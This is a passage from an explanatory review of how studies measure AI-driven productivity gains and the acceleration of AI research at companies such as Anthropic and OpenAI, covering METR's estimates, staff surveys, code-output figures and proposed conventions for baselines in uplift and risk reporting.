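4. The gain in output is 0.11 × ln(5) ≈ 0.177, or about 17% as METR rounds it.

Spread over ten years, the gain adds about 1.8% a year to labour productivity, which Anthropic says would double the growth rate the US has had since 2019.

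The formula in the fourth step assumes that people keep spending the same share of their time on each kind of task after AI speeds some tasks up, as METR's engineer did. Even if the fivefold speedup held for all of that 11%, the gain would depend on the measure. It would be 10% on old tasks (1 ÷ (0.89 + 0.11 ÷ 5) = 1.096) and 44% on new tasks (0.89 + 0.11 × 5 = 1.44).

METR thinks 17% is probably too high, although O*NET describes people's old tasks, which might suggest it is too low. METR argues that an O*NET task is a group of many smaller jobs, and people shift towards the ones AI does quickly. "Prepare memos", for example, covers both memos that Claude can write from a document the user pastes in and memos that depend on a week of conversations with colleagues. The transcripts include only the memos people brought to Claude. If AI makes those 5 times as fast, people may write many more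 of them while the total time they work on memos stays the same, and the data would look the same as Tamkin and McCrory's.

The size of the error depends on how much of the old work was suited to AI, which no one has measured. If the fivefold speedup applied to only a fifth of the hours people used to spend on these groups of tasks, and the rest didn't change, the share of wages affected would be 2.2% instead of 11%, and the gain would fall from 17.7% to 3.5%.

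Anthropic acknowledges that the estimate leaves out time people spend on a task outside the conversation, such as checking the answer. It also relies on Claude's guesses about how long tasks would take without AI. METR notes that when Anthropic compared such guesses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with software tickets, the correlation was only 0.46 to 0.48. In January 2026, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, by Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, adjusted for how reliably Claude completes each task. This lowered the estimated gain from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year, according to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*. But the report still used whole O*NET tasks, so METR's objection applies to the lower figure too.

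### Estimates from agents' transcripts

METR's estimate that AI sped up seven of its staff by 1.5 to 13 times also covers only the work they gave to AI. METR based it on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts. GPT-5 estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, and METR told it to ignore failed requests, abandoned work and time spent setting up the agents.

GPT-5's estimates put the 34 tasks METR checked in roughly the same order as people's estimates did, with a correlation of 0.83. But when several staff members estimated their own speedup over a few days, each gave a lower figure than the transcript method did. People who specialise in a kind of work do it faster than the generic "experienced software engineer" on whom GPT-5 based its estimates.

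The gain over a whole working day is smaller than the gain in coding speed. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding 4 times as fast with Claude Code and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day's work would take 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours, so the gain on new tasks is 2.5 times. If the researcher already spent half the day coding before using AI, the gain on old tasks is 1.6 times, and under METR's square-root rule the gain in value is 2 times.

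Epoch AI applied a similar method to OpenAI's public repository for Codex. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each code change by hand. Among 41 core contributors, 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced code that would have taken more than 24 hours to write unaided, compared with 2% a year earlier. The earlier figure is based on only two days out of 101, and the three models often disagreed. For the median code change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The rise suggests that some engineers have become much faster at producing code for a product. It provides little evidence about AI research, most of which happens outside public repositories.

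### What AI companies' own staff report

Productivity figures from AI companies' staff attract attention because these staff build the next models, so AI may improve faster if it makes them much more productive. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, they said they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. They also said that 27% of the work Claude helped with wouldn't have been done otherwise.

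The last figure shows how far the 50% could overstate the gain in value. Suppose an engineer went from producing 100 units of work to 150, and Claude helped with 90 of the 150, including 24 units of extra work. If the extra work is worth as much as the rest, the gain is 50%. If it is worth nothing, the gain is about 26%. Some of the extra work had clear uses, since Anthropic found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed small annoyances that people would normally put off. The first item on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked for the respondent's name, which may have discouraged employees from calling the company's product useless.

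Later surveys gave larger numbers. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card of February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 staff members, whose estimates ranged from 30% to 700%. The mean was 152% and the median 100%. Without the 700% estimate, the mean would be about 115%, so the median is the better summary. In a risk report that month, Anthropic also used an internal staff survey to argue that the model was unlikely to automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey was weak evidence because it had few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

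In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a productivity gain of about 4 times, based on a Slack poll of roughly 130 Anthropic staff. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed the figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A true gain of that size would have made Greenblatt expect powerful AI much sooner, but it wasn't clear what the figure measured. Greenblatt's own guess was about 1.55 times. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff answer such questions with the gain on new tasks in mind, which would explain part of the difference.

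Companies also publish figures on how much their staff use agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation in mid-August. The ratios cover different groups of staff, and neither measures how much useful work an agent does in an hour. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI text in June 2026 as in November 2025, but this does not mean the median researcher became 50 times as productive.

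Much of that output needs a person's attention. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for people, and that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Wilmers and colleagues also found that the same employees produced more after adopting new AI tools than before, though some may have adopted them just as their workload was growing.

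OpenAI found that its researchers were running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But the company had much more computing power by then, so the rise doesn't show how much AI agents contributed. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

### From eight times the code to the speed of research

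Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The amount of code each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was 8 times as high.

In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much more research that implies. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that the value of research is the square root of code times other work, the same rule METR used for its engineer. If other work doesn't change, 8 times the code makes research √8 ≈ 2.83 times as valuable. Kwa found that the result barely changes if code and other work are somewhat better or worse substitutes. If they are poor substitutes, extra code adds less value, but coding must have become much faster for people to write 8 times as much of it, which frees more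 time for other work.

The calculation depends more on whether today's lines of code are as useful as the old ones. In METR's first trial, the same developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI as when they could not. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the real increase is 4.4 times rather than 8, and the research gain is about 2.1 times. Nate Rush, who disagrees with Kwa about how much weight to give the 8-times figure, assumes that AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it has very little value. That leaves about 2.5 times as much real code and a gain of 1.6 times, compared with Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 times.

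A more productive researcher doesn't speed up AI research by the same factor, because research also needs computing power. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Greenblatt:

- speed of research = (gain in researchers' output)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

The table shows what different estimates would mean if computing power stayed the same.

| Estimate of the gain per researcher | Gain | Speed of AI research |
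|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff poll, April 2026 | 4 | 2.1 times |
| Kwa, from 8 times the code | 2.83 | 1.8 times |
| METR's survey, median value in March 2026 | 2 | 1.5 times |
| Kwa's method with Rush's discounts | 1.6 | 1.3 times |

Anthropic judged in the same April system card that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, which seems to conflict with the first row. The two could be compatible if staff were reporting speed on new tasks. In METR's example with the engineer, a 4-times gain on new tasks corresponds to making code changes 7 times as fast and producing about 2.6 (√7) times as much value. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then run about 1.7 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, and slightly different ones would change every row.

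### Measuring the pace of progress instead

METR has since tried to measure the speed of research from its results. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, drawing on internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

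The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once it included recent unreleased models. With other companies' models included, METR's figure falls to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

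Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That equals Kwa's figure in the table, but the baselines differ. Kwa compares 2026 with a period when Anthropic's engineers wrote nearly all of their code by hand. METR's baseline runs to October 2025, when Claude Code was already in use, so its figure leaves out whatever AI had contributed by then.

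Small differences in these estimates can affect safety decisions. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

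Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could have helped other AI developers move faster.

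## Proposed conventions for comparable results

If Anthropic published the material it removed, outsiders could check METR's estimate, but they still couldn't compare it with an estimate that uses a different baseline. Paskov and colleagues gathered proposals for solving this problem in 16 interviews in July and August 2025, which formed the basis of their May 2026 paper. Other researchers have written checklists for reporting results. None of these conventions is in general use, but their likely effect is easy to test on existing results.

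### Control conditions and reference points

Paskov and colleagues use "control condition" for the comparison within a study and "baseline" for a reference point that lets readers compare the sizes of effects across studies or years. METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5, for example, had a control condition (Claude Opus 4.6) but shares no baseline with the Copilot trials.

The interviewees described nine problems, which Paskov and colleagues sorted by how far they are peculiar to language models.

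| How new the problem is | Problems |
|---|---|
| New with language models | The model changes during the study |
| Familiar, but the usual remedies fall short | Choosing a control condition; uneven skill with AI; contamination; participants' expectations of AI |
| Familiar, and the usual remedies mostly work | Tasks that cover only some ways of doing a job; recruiting the right people; missing documentation; applying results to later models |

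Participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations may lead them to try harder or give up sooner. Missing documentation makes even published results hard to use. One interviewee couldn't tell from AI companies' reports whether participants had a day or a week.

Paskov and colleagues present their nine solutions without advocating any one of them. They invited 53 people and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked at an AI company. Three of the 16 studies they discussed will probably never be public, and no reporting convention can help with those.

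### Three checklists

*Human baselines in model evaluations need rigor and transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) includes a reporting checklist for studies that compare a model with people. Reports of these studies often leave out basic facts. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those reports stated a time limit for the people. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, reports should state how many people took part, how researchers recruited them, their qualifications and the resources they could use.

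Answers to such questions would help readers avoid equating the task lengths in GDPval with those in METR's time horizons, but wouldn't show them how to convert one into the other.

Lijo borrowed the form of Wei's checklist for claims about time saved. The ten points are, in brief:

1. Name the average behind the headline, and the tasks and people it covers.
2. Time people with and without AI instead of asking them how much time they saved.
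3. Have someone check finished work from both groups without knowing which group produced it.
4. If AI saves time but adds errors, or the reverse, give the break-even cost of an error.
5. Record the time people spend on checking and repairs, where the study can log it.
6. Report the cost of running the AI in money, separately from time.
7. Allow for the fact that each worker contributes several tasks when calculating margins of error.
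8. Define subgroups before seeing the data, or choose them on one part of the data and measure them on another.
9. Support any claim that drafts need no review with enough error-free checks, about 3 divided by the acceptable error rate.
10. Register the analysis in advance and state the study's power, meaning its chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

Naming an average is inexpensive, as Lijo writes all of this is, but the ninth point is expensive. A firm that can accept errors in 1% of drafts needs to check about 300 and find no errors to be reasonably confident that it meets that limit. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes per review, that takes 545 hours of expert time.

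The checklist also has a gap. It doesn't ask what the control group could use or which model the study tested, so two studies could meet all ten points and still have different baselines. The 33 guidelines by Kelly and colleagues cover the control condition. They also include a template for stating a result in one sentence, with the people, the AI, the effect, the comparison and the period. The two trials at the start of the subject would read roughly like this:

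- Among 95 freelancers writing a set program in May and June 2022, access to Copilot cut the time of those who finished by 55.8% (21% to 89%), compared with internet search and Stack Overflow.
- Among 16 maintainers working on their own projects between February and June 2025, permission to use AI raised the time per task by 19% (2% to 39%), compared with search and no generative AI.

In this form the results no longer look contradictory, although nobody could calculate one from the other.

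Kelly and colleagues also recommend that new claims have a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Judging by the published intervals and standard errors, Peng's result, from a trial of a single exercise, passes (p ≈ 0.001), while the combined Copilot result from three companies (p ≈ 0.01) and Becker's slowdown (p ≈ 0.03) do not. Meeting the stricter threshold with the same chance of detecting an effect takes about 70% more participants. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines improves research.

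### What the control group may use

The easiest convention to adopt is describing the workflow that AI displaces. A study would list the tools, colleagues and procedures people relied on before, instead of calling the control condition "no AI". One of Paskov's interviewees pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot. The description takes a paragraph to write, or a few days of observation if nobody knows how the staff work.

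In customer support, such a description would include the searchable library of replies that Alibaba's control group had. But nobody timed Alibaba's staff without the library, so readers couldn't work out how much it contributed to the gap between the 1.1% cut in chat time at Alibaba and the 8.5% cut at the American software company.

Interviewees suggested going further by agreeing on a standard set of permitted tools for each common setting, such as academic research or professional services, and giving it to every control group in that setting. The two biology trials of 2026 permitted nearly the same tools. Hong and colleagues let their control group use search engines, public databases, preprint servers and online textbooks, while Zhang and colleagues allowed ordinary search and other sources without language models. An identical list would have removed small differences in enforcement,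 but most of the gap between the two results (4.16 times and 1.42 times) probably comes from differences between the tasks.

A standard set also becomes outdated. If researchers keep the 2023 list, the control group works less and less like people outside the trial, but if they update it, new results can't be compared directly with old ones.

A trial with three groups (no AI, existing AI and new AI) measures the new tool against both baselines, so researchers don't have to choose between them. If Demirer and colleagues had randomly assigned developers in 2025 to no AI, autocomplete or an agent, they could have measured directly how much agents improve on autocomplete, which their matched comparison left uncertain.

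Adding a third group means a trial needs 50% more participants to keep each comparison as precise as it would be with two. Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview had all three groups, but they contained six, ten and twelve people. The design also needs a group without AI, and many developers in METR's second trial refused to join such a group. Hong's team found 76 novices for one, though, so the design may suit safety trials better than software trials.

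### Freezing the model and repeating the tasks

Several interviewees could not tell which version of a model their participants were using. They proposed that providers guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, label every version and give researchers secure access to stored copies. The label would have to cover the safeguards and added tools as well as the model, since a change in any of them can alter the results.

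In OpenAI's GPT-4 biology trial, biologists and students used different versions of the model. If both groups had used the same fixed version, their gains would have been comparable, though still too imprecise to rank. But for security reasons, a company may not want to give students a model without safeguards.

Freezing a model matters less when an update reaches every participant at the same time. Paskov and colleagues note that the comparison between groups may then remain fair, although it measures a changing tool over a period instead of one model. In a trial that lasts months, such as Anthropic's with social scientists, this result may be more useful, since a frozen tool would be out of date before the trial ended.

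Researchers could also repeat a fixed set of tasks with each new model. The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes about 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI, at a cost of roughly $10,000 per model. That pays for one engineer per task at $200 an hour. Having three engineers do each task would give a steadier average but cost $30,000. The post saves money by estimating how long the tasks take without AI. If they took ten hours each, timing one engineer on all of them would cost another $100,000.

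METR's two developer trials are a natural test, because the developers worked on different tasks each time. But METR could not have reused the first set of tasks, because the developers had already fixed those issues and would remember the fixes, and anyone who hadn't seen the issues would probably not know the code.

The post raises two more objections. Old tasks become easy enough for AI to complete alone, so the person adds nothing. AI companies also have a strong incentive to train models on whatever engineers currently do, which would make the speedup on such tasks larger than on a normal week's work.

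### Skill, averages and quality

To compare gains by expertise, researchers can test each participant without AI on separate tasks before the trial, so that a lucky or unlucky score doesn't affect both the measure of skill and the measure of improvement. Kelly and colleagues recommend measuring both job skill and skill with AI before assigning anyone to a group. The testing is cheap, but checking whether AI helps one group more than another takes about four times as many people as checking whether it helps on average.

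Cui and colleagues found that Copilot helped newer developers most, while Daniotti and colleagues found that AI use was associated with more output only among senior developers. Giving every developer a short coding test without AI would have shown whether these findings about skill conflict or the studies just define skill differently. Daniotti's team couldn't give one because it studied about 100,000 people through their public code. Past code might substitute for a test, but it reflects how much people choose to publish as well as their skill. A test also wouldn't separate general skill from familiarity with a particular project.

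A report can name the average it uses in one sentence, and for METR's trials the choice of average changes the result. Lijo calculated both the average on the log scale and the ratio of total hours for the first trial and for the developers who returned for the second.

| Average | Time ratio, first trial | Time ratio, second trial | Fall between trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log scale | 1.19 | 0.82 | 31% |
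| Total hours | 1.24 | 0.75 | 40% |

A reader who compared 1.19 from one trial with 0.75 from the other would calculate a fall of 37%, which is correct for neither average. Stating which average each figure uses would prevent that mistake, but it would not make up for the developers and tasks missing from the second trial, which is why Lijo draws no conclusion from that trial.

In both the writing trial by Noy and Zhang and the Procter & Gamble trial, graders scored quality blind, and AI raised it by 0.45 and 0.37 standard deviations, respectively. These gains may not be comparable, because the size of a standard deviation depends on how much the participants' work varies and how much the graders disagree. Kelly and colleagues suggest a minimum reliability of 0.70 for grades. In the writing trial, graders' scores had a correlation of 0.44, so averaging all three graders gives a reliability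 of about 0.70 (3 × 0.44 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.44)), barely meeting that minimum.

Neither trial counted factual errors, so nobody can calculate a break-even cost for either one. Even a good check misses some errors, but Lijo points out that missing the same share in both groups makes the difference look smaller and can't create one. Blinding can fail if AI work is recognisably longer, as it was at Procter & Gamble.

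### Old tasks and new tasks

METR distinguishes the gain on old tasks from the gain on new ones, and a study that reported both would usually give a lower and an upper limit for the gain in value. The calculation needs four totals, and researchers can observe only two of them:

- the hours people spent on their old tasks without AI, if anyone kept records
- the hours they spend on their new tasks with AI

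They have to estimate how long the old tasks would take with AI and how long the new ones would take without it. The second estimate is harder because many of the new tasks are ones nobody would have done by hand. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the theory for any number of tasks, again assuming that people choose the most valuable mix.

Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 4 times in April 2026, while the median technical worker in METR's (2026) survey reported up to 2 times as much value. The next table shows three possible meanings of "4 times", using METR's example of an engineer who splits the day evenly between code and documents.

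| What "4 times" measures | Gain on old tasks | Gain in value | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on the tasks AI helps with | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Speed on all of today's tasks | 1.75 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Value of all output | 1.9 | 4.0 | 8.5 |

In the first row, the estimates of 4 times and 2 times agree exactly. In the last row, Anthropic's staff gained twice as much as the people METR surveyed. If the poll had asked about old and new tasks separately, readers would know which row applies, though they would still be relying on people's own estimates.

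### One standard baseline or one for each decision

Even if every study named its baseline, researchers would still have to decide which one to use. Most of the debate about this choice concerns safety. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that AI developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Comparing with existing models can allow many small increases in risk to add up, a "boiling frog" problem that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also raises.

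Some companies have fixed a date for their baselines. According to the summary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares help for novices in biology and chemistry with the tools available in 2021, and AI's help to OpenAI's researchers with their own 2024 baseline. Anthropic's biology policy uses 2023. ChatGPT appeared between 2021 and 2023, so a baseline of 2023 tools could include it, unlike one of 2021 tools. A fixed baseline makes one company's results comparable over time, but results from two companies are comparable only if both use the same date.

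The opposing view is that a baseline should match the decision it informs. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list four possible baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. They write that the right choice may depend on the context or objective. Paskov's interviewees took a similar view of control conditions. For models that anyone can download, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing them with existing tools and proprietary models, because a release adds little risk if it only copies abilities that people can already get cheaply.

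A company that is free to choose its baseline can also pick a convenient one. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies' safety policies referred to competitors' models, and some would let the company weaken its safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. The company would have to judge the rival's model and safeguards from outside. The argument that weaker safeguards would then add little risk also fails for harms that grow with the number of users. Williams and colleagues note that an airline could not reasonably ask a regulator for looser rules because a competitor had killed more people. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful for a single release, but warns that making this the rule could let total risk grow exponentially.

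The two sides are answering different questions. A firm deciding whether to buy an upgrade needs to know what the upgrade would change, while a regulator tracking the total needs to know how much has changed since a fixed date. One study can report both figures if it has the resources for the extra group. Paskov's interviewees wanted standard sets of baselines and also wanted each baseline to match its decision. These requests are consistent if the standard set is used in addition to the baseline that matches the decision.

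A fixed baseline becomes harder to observe each year. Researchers can no longer recruit programmers with the habits of 2021, and fewer programmers will work without AI. Researchers could instead measure each model against the one before and multiply the gains, but the errors also compound. If each comparison is accurate to within 20% and the errors are independent, the combined figure after four comparisons could be about 30% too low or 44% too high. The method also assumes that the gains come from the same kind of task, but the tasks change as the models improve.
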